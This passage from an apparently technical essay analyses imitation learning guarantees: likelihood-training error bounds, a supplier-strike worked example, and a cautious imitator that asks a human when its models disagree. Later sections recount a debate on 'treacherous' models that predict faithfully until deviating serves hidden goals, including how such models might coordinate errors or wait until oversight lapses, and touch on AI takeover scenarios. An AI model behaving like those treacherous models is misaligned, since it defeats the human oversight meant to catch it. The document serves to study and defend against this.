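where H counts short sequences of actions and E is the total learning error, measured on the human's runs. A smaller tolerance reduces the first term and increases the second. For 100 sequences, keeping each term at 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.0001 and a total learning error of at most one ten-billionth. They also have to assume that stabilising controllers are available for every demonstration. Engineers can compute these in a simulator, and many robots already have them built in, but no equivalent exists for an office clerk.

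The main guarantee also compares the human and the imitator one time step at a time. It limits the probability of a collision at step 60, and adding up the limits for every step gives a looser limit on the probability of a collision at any time. It does not cover patterns across steps, such as ten errors in a row. If the log contained only account numbers, the imitator that flips a coin for each invoice would score zero on this measure but split 99.8% of batches. Block and colleagues can also match the joint distribution of actions across steps, but only under stronger conditions, which they show are necessary.

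## How likelihood training behaves inside and outside the model class

Training with log loss selects the policy in the model class that gives the recorded runs the highest probability, which may not be the policy closest to the clerk's. This method works very well if the class contains the clerk's policy, but otherwise the selected policy can be far worse than the best one in the class, even with unlimited recordings.

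### A bound without the horizon

Assume for now that the clerk's policy is in the class, and that the class is a finite list of |Π| policies. The company records n independent runs and keeps the policy with the lowest total log loss. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here δ is the chance that the recordings are too unrepresentative for the bound to hold. The horizon H does not appear in the bound. It holds for clerks who act partly at random, and it requires no assumption about how errors at different steps are related.

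The proof of the bound treats each run as a single draw from P. If a candidate's trajectory law Q is at squared Hellinger distance D from P, then the average of √(Q/P) over the clerk's runs is 1 − D/2. The product of these square roots over n independent recordings has average (1 − D/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD/2).

Training can pick the candidate over the clerk's own policy only if the candidate gives the recordings at least as much probability, which makes this number 1 or more. The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is no greater than its average, so training picks the candidate with probability at most exp(−nD/2). The probability that training picks any candidate at distance D or more is therefore at most |Π| exp(−nD/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D gives the bound.

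Log loss makes this possible because its sum over the steps scores each run as a whole. A simpler loss, the number of wrong predictions, works equally well if the clerk is predictable and training finds a policy that makes no mistakes. But Foster and colleagues show that if the policy is wrong on a fraction ε of steps, the imitator's shortfall in performance can grow in proportion to Hε.

### How many recordings the company needs

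Suppose the company wants a TV of at most one in a million, with 99% confidence. For a predictable clerk, TV is at most the squared Hellinger distance, because any departure by the imitator is something the clerk never does. For a clerk who acts partly at random, TV can be as large as the Hellinger distance itself. The squared distance then has to be 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, which takes a million times as many recordings.

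| Model class | Recordings for a predictable clerk | Recordings for a clerk who acts partly at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 policies | 23 million | 23 trillion |
| Network with a million 16-bit parameters | 22 trillion | 22 million trillion |

At a thousand batches a day, even the smallest of these numbers would take 63 years to collect.

The figures are upper limits. Many settings of a network's parameters produce nearly the same policy, so counting every setting overstates how many recordings are needed. But the company would still need not much less than a few million. It takes about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing a situation that arises once in a million runs, and until that situation appears, the data contain no direct evidence of what the clerk would do in it. A random clerk also does take more recordings to imitate, because telling a fair coin from one that lands heads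 50.0001% of the time takes hundreds of billions of flips.

Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional recordings than improving closeness because δ appears inside the logarithm. For the class of 1,000 policies, going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence takes 80% more recordings.

### What parameter sharing contributes

The horizon can still affect how many recordings are needed, because a longer horizon can make the class larger. If the assistant has a separate rule for each of 100 steps, with 1,000 candidates for each rule, the class contains 1,000¹⁰⁰ policies. The logarithm of its size rises from 6.9 to 691, and the company needs 1.4 billion recordings instead of 23 million.

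Most networks avoid this by using the same parameters at every step, which Foster and colleagues call parameter sharing. Longer runs then add no new parameters, so the logarithm stays the same, provided one class of policies is rich enough for runs of every length.

Foster and colleagues tested this with trained neural networks as demonstrators. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure earns reward by walking to the right, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player earns it by destroying enemies. The imitator had the same architecture as the demonstrator but started from random parameters, so its model class contained the demonstrator's policy. They varied the run length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to make different lengths comparable. For a fixed number of recordings, the imitator's shortfall in reward hardly changed with run length in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank slightly,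 perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

The shortfall did grow with length in two other tasks. One was to complete a sequence of brackets by closing each open one in the right order, and the other was to steer a car around obstacles, where the growth was mild. The researchers trained a new demonstrator for each length in these tasks. The bracket network's weights grew markedly with length, which suggests that longer sequences needed a more complex policy. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound is independent of the horizon only if the model class does not have to grow.

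These experiments support the theory for average reward, which an accident in one run in a million would barely change. The demonstrators were also networks that the imitator could represent exactly, which is much less likely with a human demonstrator.

### Imitating the clerk's slips

The bound guarantees that the imitator stays close to the clerk in the recordings, including the clerk's slips. A company might prefer an assistant that behaves as the clerk does without the slips. Sriraman and colleagues study this problem by assuming that the demonstrator follows a clean policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from some other source.

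They prove that learning the clean policy from recordings alone can take a number of runs that grows exponentially with H, even if the class contains that policy and the learner knows how the slips arise. The required number is roughly proportional to one over the share of runs without a slip. If the clerk slips at 1% of steps, that share is 37% for runs of 100 steps but only 0.004% for runs of 1,000. If the learner can act for itself and ask the demonstrator, who still slips, what to do in the situations it reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

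### A rare kind of batch

When the class does not contain the clerk's policy, theorists compare the trained policy with the best one in the class. The **approximation factor** C is the multiplier in a guarantee of the form

squared Hellinger distance ≤ C × floor + ε

where ε is an error that more recordings can reduce to zero. A factor of 1 would mean that training finds the best available policy once it has enough data.

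*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the factor for log loss is large. In the clerk's version, each batch contains 10,000 orders, each sent to one of two suppliers. In nearly every batch, the clerk flips a fair coin to choose the supplier for each order. In one batch in 10,000, the second supplier is on strike, so the clerk sends every order to the first.

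The assistant can see whether there is a strike, but its policy has only one adjustable number, θ, which lies between 0 and 1 and affects both kinds of batch. The probability that it chooses the first supplier is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ/100)) in an ordinary batch, and 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) in a strike batch

The table compares the two ends of the range.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier's share, ordinary batch | 50% | 50.25% |
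| First supplier's share, strike batch | 50% | 73% |
| Total variation distance | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.062 |
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.44 |

With θ = 0, the assistant behaves exactly like the clerk except during a strike, so the total variation distance between them is 0.0001. Likelihood training selects θ = 1, where the distance is about 2,000 times as large.

It does so because all 10,000 orders in a strike batch count towards the loss. At θ = 0, each order adds log 2, or 0.69, so the batch's loss is 6,931, which contributes 0.69 to the average over all batches. Moving to θ = 1 reduces that contribution to 0.31. It also adds 0.125 to the loss in an ordinary batch, but the reduction of 0.38 is larger.

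TV, by contrast, counts a strike batch only once, however many of its orders go wrong. Even at θ = 1, the assistant's strike batches do not match the clerk's, since 27% of the orders still go to the supplier on strike.

The result is a systematic bias toward the first supplier in ordinary batches, where it receives 25 extra orders per batch on average. The probability that it gets more than 5,012 orders rises from 40% to 60%. This harms nobody if the suppliers are equally good. But if θ controlled how readily the assistant approved payments, the same bias would add 25 approvals to a typical batch because of an emergency that arises once in 10,000 batches.

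The assistant's choices within a batch do not depend on its earlier ones, so this differs from the familiar problem of one mistake leading to another. More recordings do not help. A set of 1,000 recordings has a 90% chance of containing no strike batch, in which case training selects a θ close to 0. A million recordings contain about 100 strike batches, and training then selects a θ at or close to 1.

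The approximation factor here is about 300. If batches get longer and strikes correspondingly rarer, the best available TV falls as 1/H while the trained assistant's TV stays near 0.2, so the factor grows in proportion to H.

A model with a separate setting for strike batches could do much better in both cases. The example therefore shows what can happen when one parameter has to cover two situations, but not how often this conflict arises in large networks.

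Foster and colleagues give a horizon-free bound for a clerk outside the class, but it measures the floor with the stricter χ² divergence, which is the average of P/Q over the clerk's runs, minus 1. This divergence becomes enormous if the assistant gives even a few of the clerk's runs extremely low probability. In the strike example its lowest possible value has more than 1,300 digits, so the bound is useless there.

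### Limiting the influence of any one run

Rohatgi and colleagues had already proved that the factor for log loss can grow in proportion to H, and asked whether another method could avoid this. One can, if computing time is unlimited. It compares candidates in pairs and gives each recording only a limited influence. For two candidates with trajectory laws Q₀ and Q₁, the score of a recorded run is

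(√(Q₁/Q₀) − 1) / (√(Q₁/Q₀) + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. A positive score favours Q₁.

In the strike example, let Q₀ be the law with θ = 0 and Q₁ the law with θ = 1. Under log loss, one strike batch favours θ = 1 by 3,799. Under the bounded score, it favours θ = 1 by at most 1, which adds at most 0.0001 to the average over all batches. Ordinary batches favour θ = 0 by an average of about 0.03, so θ = 0 has the better average under that score.

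The full method picks the candidate that does best in its least favourable comparison. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that its approximation factor is a constant independent of H, so the recordings contain enough information to find a nearly optimal policy. But the method must search over pairs of policies and multiply H ratios for every run, which makes it impractical for large classes.

The bounded score is practical for choosing from a short list of candidates, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it to protect log loss against unlucky data. Among 1,000 recordings there is a 10% chance of at least one strike batch, and one is enough to push θ to 1. They therefore divide the recordings into parts, train a separate imitator on each of several parts, and use the remaining parts to choose among the imitators with the bounded score. This removes the effect of bad luck but not the growth with H, because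 with enough data every part contains some strikes.

Log loss also rules out an otherwise perfect candidate that gives zero probability to something the clerk did even once. Mixing a little of the demonstrator's policy into each candidate during training solves this, but it requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which recordings of a person do not contain.

### Limits on efficient methods

The growth can also occur with losses other than log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that builds the policy one step at a time can have a factor of order H, even if it is given the demonstrator's exact policy up to the current step. Such a method fixes the policy for an early step before using any information about later steps, although the best choice may depend on them. The result covers next-token training with any loss summed over steps, provided each step has its own parameters.

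That theorem is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. The floor in its proof is 2⁻ᴴ, which is less than 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, so multiplying it by 100 still leaves a negligible error. The proof also does not cover models that share parameters across steps. The strike example has neither limitation, but it applies only to log loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues study whether a method that uses whole runs could be both fast and accurate, for models in which each action has two options and a weighted sum of known features determines the probabilities. They relate this question to a problem called learning parity with noise. In that problem, someone secretly picks some positions in a string of bits. Each example gives a random string and reports whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd, but some of the reports are false. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn to predict the reports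 for long strings, and some cryptography depends on there being none.

If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can have a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of the larger of H and the number of parameters. This does not rule out factors such as √H. Rohatgi and colleagues reduced the factor to H/K by learning K actions at a time, but the computing time rises steeply with K.

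Jiang and colleagues have found an efficient method with a factor of order √H for the same two-option models. During training, each recorded run shifts the parameters, and a run that the model fits poorly can shift them by an amount proportional to H. Their method gives the runs weights between 0 and 1 so that a few extreme runs cannot dominate. The rule for choosing the weights penalizes discounting many typical runs more heavily than discounting a few exceptional ones.

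The method then adds back a small multiple, τ, of the original unweighted pull, which it needs to make steady progress. If the best policy fails to explain a fraction α of the runs, the remaining error is about α/τ + τHα. Lowering τ raises the first term and reduces the second. The two are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H × α.

When the model has d < √H parameters, a different version of the method keeps the error within a factor of order d of the floor. The strike example has only one parameter, so the error there stays within a constant multiple of the floor.

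They also prove that, in general, no efficient method that must return a policy from the class can improve on the √H factor. The proof assumes that no fast randomised algorithm can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which nearly all computer scientists believe. The proof turns a hard labelling puzzle into a learning problem. If the puzzle has a solution, some policy is almost perfect. Otherwise, every policy has a bias of about 1/√H per action in a fixed share of the runs. That bias is just large enough to detect in a single run of H actions, so an efficient method with a much smaller factor could solve the puzzle.

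The table shows how small the floor would have to be to guarantee a squared Hellinger distance of about 10⁻⁶ with 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Approximation factor | Floor required |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded comparison of all candidates (impractical) | constant | 10⁻⁶ |
| Reweighting by Jiang and colleagues | 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Log loss with the safeguards above | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

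No one yet knows whether an efficient method could do better than √H by returning a policy from outside the class. These results are also worst-case results for a simple kind of model. Language models are far more flexible, and nobody has measured their approximation factors.

### Whether the choice of distance is to blame

Xu and colleagues argue that the growth with H is a "metric-induced artifact" of using Hellinger distance. They prove that when both the floor and the result are measured in forward KL over whole runs, log loss has an approximation factor of 1 + ε for any positive ε, whatever the horizon. The error from limited data grows in proportion to H, but they consider this preferable because more recordings can reduce that error but not an approximation factor.

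With unlimited data, log loss selects the policy with the smallest forward KL, so it achieves a factor of 1 in KL by definition. Xu and colleagues add a guarantee for a limited number of recordings. They also prove that no method can reliably achieve a factor of exactly 1 with an error that shrinks as fast as H/n. In the worst case, the error shrinks only as H/√n.

We can test the argument on the strike example. Likelihood training selects θ = 1, which has the lowest forward KL in the class, so the factor in KL is indeed 1. But that KL is 0.44. Strike batches alone contribute at least 0.31 at every θ, and recordings cannot reduce this. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.44 guarantees only that TV is at most 0.47. For an event that the clerk never causes, the same KL limits the imitator's probability of causing it only to 35%, although the class contains a policy that would keep the probability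 of every such event below 0.01%.

Measuring in KL therefore moves the growth from the factor to the floor without removing it. Jiang and colleagues also note that the KL floor can exceed the Hellinger floor by a multiple that grows with H. The growth is real for anyone who cares about the probabilities of events. Both theories describe the same trained assistant, and with that assistant the first supplier gets more than 5,012 orders in 60% of batches instead of 40%.

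Xu and colleagues are right that KL matches what log loss minimises, and it can also be the better guide when harm adds up over a run. With θ = 0, the assistant sends an average of 0.5 orders per batch to a supplier on strike, compared with 0.27 when θ = 1. A company that pays a fixed price for each such order, and does not mind the bias in ordinary batches, would prefer the policy that likelihood training selects.

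### Forward KL on long runs

Forward KL can also be large on long runs when the class does contain the clerk's policy. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a one-parameter class in which, for any method that returns a policy from the class, some demonstrator in the class leaves a forward KL of at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. With 10,000 steps and 2,500 recordings, that is a KL of 1, at which Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that TV is at most 0.71. The Hellinger bound for such classes, however, shrinks roughly as 1/n and depends on H at most logarithmically. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on a graph reasoning task, the KL at the end of training also grew in proportion to sequence length.

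They suggest measuring **coverage** instead, the share of the demonstrator's runs that are at least N times less likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. A smaller share is better. In their experiment, coverage did not grow with length, and it predicted whether the model would find a correct answer in many attempts better than KL did.

Coverage suits that purpose but offers little protection against accidents. An assistant that copies the clerk in 10% of runs and causes a disaster in the other 90% would still have perfect coverage at N = 11, because each of the clerk's runs is exactly one tenth as likely under the assistant as under the clerk.

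Reverse KL, which is stricter about rare events, does not avoid the problem either. Liu and colleagues find that the smallest achievable factor for reverse KL is proportional to a quantity B, which is large when a few runs account for most of the divergence. B can grow with H. In the strike example, reverse KL is infinite at every setting because the assistant always gives the supplier on strike some chance of an order.

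### What the company would have to establish

Rohatgi and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues show that a small floor in TV or Hellinger distance is not enough, because likelihood training may not select an almost perfect imitator even when the class contains one. Xu and colleagues show that a small floor in forward KL is enough, given enough recordings and a limit on how unlikely the model can make any of the clerk's actions. But they do not show that this floor is small for long runs, and in the strike example it is not. A company that relies on likelihood training would therefore need evidence that the forward KL is small.

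For a predictable clerk, that evidence is fairly easy to collect, because the assistant's average log loss on new recordings estimates the forward KL. For a clerk who acts partly at random, the log loss also includes the clerk's unpredictability, called **entropy**. A perfect copy of a clerk who flips 100 fair coins has a log loss of 69 per run, but a poor copy of a more predictable clerk could have the same log loss. Chen and colleagues point out that we cannot in general calculate the KL from recordings alone, because we don't know the demonstrator's true probabilities.

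Rare batches make the estimate even less reliable. If the company tested the assistant from the strike example on 1,000 new recordings, there would be a 90% chance that none came from a strike. In that case, the company would estimate the forward KL at about 0.125 instead of its true value of 0.44, even if it knew the clerk's entropy exactly.

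## A guarantee for an imitator that asks when unsure

The company could avoid some of these problems by keeping the clerk available. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues design a cautious imitator that hands a step to the person when it is unsure, so it does not need to learn everything in advance. It starts with no recordings and learns while it works, in one run that never restarts. They prove that events the person would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the imitator takes over.

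### From many models to one action

The imitator has a list of models of the clerk, each of which gives a probability for every action after every history. The list may be infinite. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that one model on the list is exactly the clerk's policy. Each model starts with a **prior weight**, and these weights add up to 1. Whenever the clerk acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the clerk's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The rescaled weight is the model's **posterior weight**. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged, so a wrong model gains no weight when the imitator acts on it.

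At each step the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a **top set**. A model is in this set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. With α = 10⁻⁴, the set contains at most 10,000 models.

For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the clerk to act.

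Suppose the top set contains two models when a duplicate warning appears. The correct one gives a 20% chance that the clerk overrides the warning, and the other gives 50%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it overrides the warning 20% of the time, heeds it 50% of the time, and asks the clerk in the remaining 30% of cases. The clerk overrides 20% of those warnings, so the total override rate is 20% + 0.3 × 20% = 26%.

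That is 1.3 times the clerk's own rate, and the same calculation gives a general limit. While the correct model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability of an action is at most the clerk's, and the queries add θ times the clerk's probability. So, for every action,

probability with the imitator in charge ≤ (1 + θ) × probability with the clerk in charge

An action that the clerk would never take keeps a probability of zero.

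### One well-timed error

Suppose one model matches the clerk perfectly until step 60 of a particular batch, where it predicts with certainty that the clerk will empty the company's account. This model has 1% of the weight, and the correct model has the other 99%. An imitator that averaged its models would empty the account with probability 1%.

The minimum rule gives emptying the account probability zero because the correct model does, and it gives every other action probability zero because the bad model does. The imitator is therefore certain to ask the clerk. The clerk pays the invoice as usual, which reduces the bad model's weight to zero.

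Unlike in a majority vote, one correct model in the top set is enough to block the action, even if it has 1% of the weight and the bad model has 99%, or if a thousand models make the same error at the same step. If the bad model's weight is too low for the top set, the imitator ignores it.

A wrong model can have more influence if it is only slightly wrong. When the clerk chooses between two suppliers by flipping a fair coin, a model that gives the first supplier 51% makes the imitator ask the clerk on roughly 1% of orders. The first supplier then gets 50.5% of all orders. Each answer is weak evidence against the model, so reducing its weight ten-thousandfold relative to the correct model takes about 46,000 answers, or 4.6 million orders at one question per hundred.

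### Two theorems about asking

This example also explains the form of the first theorem. When two models differ by a small amount θ, the imitator asks with probability θ, and each answer provides evidence in proportion to θ². The expected evidence per step is therefore proportional to θ³. Since a limited amount of evidence is enough to remove a wrong model, the sum of θ³ should be finite. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is. If A is the number of possible actions, w is the correct model's prior weight and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

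average of Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ s, where s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator may still ask infinitely often. If θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, while the expected number of questions would reach about 2,000 in the first million steps and keep growing without limit. But the share of steps with a question would shrink towards zero.

The second theorem concerns the condition on which the safety of the method depends:

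probability that the correct model is always in the top set ≥ 1 − α/w

The inverse of the correct model's posterior weight never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. With w = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁴, the correct model can leave the top set only if its weight falls by a factor of more than 100, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most 1%. This bound covers the imitator's whole lifetime, not just one batch. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same argument to theories of the world to bound the probability of harm.

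### Two theorems about events

The other main results require a fair environment, which responds to actions and not to who took them. Let E be the event that the correct model always stays in the top set. Over the first t steps, and given E, Cohen and colleagues limit the KL divergence between the two trajectory laws:

KL(Q||P) ≤ s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

This is reverse KL, which heavily penalises an imitator for actions the clerk never takes. The limit grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step tends to zero, but the total may keep growing.

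The last theorem limits the probability of any bad event B. With x = t²s / (27 P(B)), it states that

Q(B and E) ≤ t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³

The limit tends to zero as P(B) does, but very slowly, because P(B) appears only inside logarithms. The proof starts from the factor 1 + θ at each step. If θ were reliably small, multiplying these factors would give a good limit on Q(B)/P(B). But the first theorem limits the imitator's questions only on average, and B might occur mainly in unusual runs where it asks far more often. The rarer B is, the more unusual those runs can be.

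### The travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation of their travel agent, with three clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices about a restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The imitator has twelve probabilities to learn, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models.

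A client leaves when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under their own. A client who always wants a star leaves after a single recommendation without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps across 20 random seeds, and no client ever left. Only three-eighths of the steps include a request, so it asked a question on roughly 4% of requests.

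The imitator was cautious enough to take even unlikely models into account. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22. Another model gave it 0.11 and was still in the top set, although its weight was only about a four-millionth of the leader's. The imitator therefore used 0.11 and left the rest to the agent.

The simulation shows that the method can work with few questions under favourable conditions. The list was built to include the correct model, and none of its models was designed to behave well for a long time and then err.

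### Putting numbers into the event bound

A modest example shows how weak the event theorem is. Suppose there are two actions, the correct model has a prior weight of 0.01, α is 10⁻⁴ and the run lasts 1,000 steps. Then s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. For an event that the clerk causes once in a billion runs, the theorem's upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing it is 2.5 × 10¹⁶, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

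To bring the limit down to 1%, the clerk's probability must be below roughly exp(−8 × 10⁷), a decimal point followed by about 34 million zeros. If the clerk chose between the two actions by fair coin flip, any particular sequence of 1,000 choices would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is still far above that threshold. In practice, the theorem covers only events that the clerk would never cause. It also leaves out runs where the correct model drops out of the top set, which can add another 1%.

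Reducing α makes that second risk smaller but weakens everything else.

| α | Chance that the correct model ever leaves, at most | Steps at which the query theorem allows constant asking | Clerk's probability needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 5 × 10¹⁵ | exp(−8 × 10⁷) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 5 × 10²¹ | exp(−8 × 10⁹) |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | 5 × 10²⁷ | exp(−8 × 10¹¹) |

So nobody could use this theorem to certify a real assistant. But the numbers don't show that the imitator is dangerous, because much of the weakness comes from the proof. In the travel agent simulation, with equal prior weights, the query theorem limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator asked about 487 questions, and the expected number of questions is at least the expected value of that sum, so the sum is probably far below the limit. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and do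 not know whether it can be improved.

An earlier step of the proof gives a much better limit. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of an event, so Q(B and E) is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × P(B). For a 1% limit, the clerk's probability P(B) then has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. Even this is very pessimistic, because it assumes that θ is 1 at every step, and an imitator that always asked would leave every step to the clerk, making the two laws identical.

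The same step suggests a more practical guarantee. The imitator calculates θ before each action, so the company could add up these values during a batch and give the clerk the rest of the batch before the total exceeds 1. The factors 1 + θ then multiply to at most e, or about 2.72, which gives

Q(B) ≤ 2.72 × P(B) + α/w

This is a ratio bound with a small allowance for exceptions, and it holds however the errors are correlated. But the clerk might have to do most of the early batches, and α/w must be smaller than the risk the company will accept.

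### How many questions the imitator needs

Cohen presented an early version of the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model that has its own goals and predicts well until a false prediction would serve them. Participants in the discussion called such models treacherous.

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the imitator might have to ask far too many questions. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, every wrong model outputs the same catastrophic action, and only the correct model outputs a different one. At each of the other decisions, one wrong model differs from the rest, which are all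 right.

At every decision, one model disagrees with the rest, and the imitator cannot tell whether that model is the correct one, so it has to ask at all N decisions. The correct model's prior weight w is 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought a realistic w was probably below 2^(−100 trillion).

Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this example and added that the proven bound was worse. In the published paper, the bound on the sum of θ³ grows as 1/w⁴, because α has to be smaller than w. But Cohen thought the example unrealistic. Early on, at least half of the models that outweigh the correct one would probably mispredict almost anything the person did. Each answer would remove a large share of them, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. If this phase ended, only the correct model and the treacherous ones would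 remain, and the number of questions would depend on the ratio of their weights.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that makes this ratio explicit. It applies to a person who always responds to the same history in the same way and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Kosoy assumed that the correct model has a prior weight of at least δ, that malign models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and that the designer knows both numbers. She also assumed that predictions based only on harmless models are safe and that asking never turns safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour.

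The rule first discards every model with a prior weight below δ. At each step, p₀ is the total prior weight of the remaining models that predict action 0 and have made no mistakes so far, and p₁ is the same total for action 1. The imitator takes action 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε or if p₁ is zero. It takes action 1 in the reverse case, and otherwise it asks. When the two totals differ by more than ε, removing the malign models would not change which total is larger.

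While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After that, each answer removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total number of questions is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the imitator needs about a thousand questions, whereas 1/δ is a million. In Christiano's example, almost all the weight is on bad models, so ε/δ is about N and the rule does not reduce the number of questions.

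Christiano accepted that this settled the question for predictable people. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)², which would be a million in the same example. He also questioned whether asking is always safe, because all the well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same moment, which would itself be a correlated failure.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the difficulty isn't specific to these rules. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They avoid this by assuming that advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy comes from a class that could be learned if no mistake were fatal. Their learner then asks less and less often,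 and its total added risk of catastrophe tends to zero as the run gets longer. It needs no prior weights but must know the class. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn a high reward.

### How much weight treacherous models hold

Christiano and Cohen disagreed about the size of ε/δ. Cohen's best guess was that the correct model is simpler than a treacherous one, and so has more prior weight. A treacherous model has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to deviate, so a program that only makes the prediction should be shorter.

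Christiano replied that part of a program's computation can take more space to write down than the whole program. A program might run a short calculation that outputs a second, much longer program, and then run that. For example, a short program might simulate intelligent beings who work out how people behave. Christiano said that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the correct model to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. A prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit would then give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much weight as the correct one.

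Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to expose a single treacherous model, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that adding meaningless bits to it would produce about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models, all still simpler than the correct one, and Cohen accepted this. Cohen still expected many of them to err at the same important moments, so that one question would remove many at once. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the people who answer, which would help treacherous models as a group but not any individual model. Christiano thought that competent models would avoid the moments when a question was likely.

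The discussion did not settle the matter, and nobody knows how to measure these weights. But the dispute is mainly about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. While the correct model is in the top set, treacherous models can make the imitator ask, or shift probabilities within the limit of 1 + θ, but they cannot make it do something the person would never do. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that the treacherous models might all behave perfectly until the correct model dropped out, and then err together. Cohen replied that this would not happen if α were low enough, which the second theorem supports. But a tiny w requires an even smaller α, which makes the proven limit on the number of questions much higher.

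### From the ideal imitator to a real one

No computer can maintain weights for such an enormous list of models, so a practical imitator would have to approximate the ideal one. Kosoy suggested training several neural networks from different random starting points and having the imitator ask for help when they disagree. Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they all make the same mistake, they will not disagree, and the imitator will not ask. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also consider using several networks, but hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

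*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) takes a related approach with a small number of models. For two models, the method limits the probability of any unsafe set of outputs to a multiple of the probability that the safer model gives it, and may decline to answer when the models agree too little. This works if at least one model is safe, but offers little protection if both give the same unsafe output a high probability.

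The ideal imitator has the same weakness when the correct model is missing from its list, because disagreement reveals a mistake only if at least one model in the top set does not make it. Suppose the clerk refuses a payment because of a letter on the desk, but every model's input is limited to the screen. If all the models give a 95% probability that the clerk will pay, the imitator pays in at least 95% of cases and asks in at most 5%.

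Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a correct model is infeasible in many settings, because "there will always be mismatch between a computational model" and the real person. They have no general advice for estimating w, which the designer needs in order to choose α. They think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a particular bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this.

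## Does systematic error defeat the safety argument for imitators?

A systematic error cannot break the event inequality, Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV(P, Q), because the inequality holds for every pattern of errors. But it can make the distance large, or make it large only in situations where nobody measured it. A safety argument built on the inequality needs four premises:

1. A person in the imitator's position would almost never cause the catastrophe.
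2. The distance between the two trajectory laws is smaller than the risk we are willing to accept.
3. The situations the imitator meets in use resemble those in the demonstrations.
4. The distance covers the whole deployment, including every copy and every run.

If all four are true, a catastrophe is unlikely however strongly the errors are correlated.

### What a person would do with the same power

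Cohen and Hutter support the first premise by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept humanity's extinction. They add that imitation training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who expects such a system to cause extinction should justify every step of the scenario. Most of their paper is a response to six attempts to do so.

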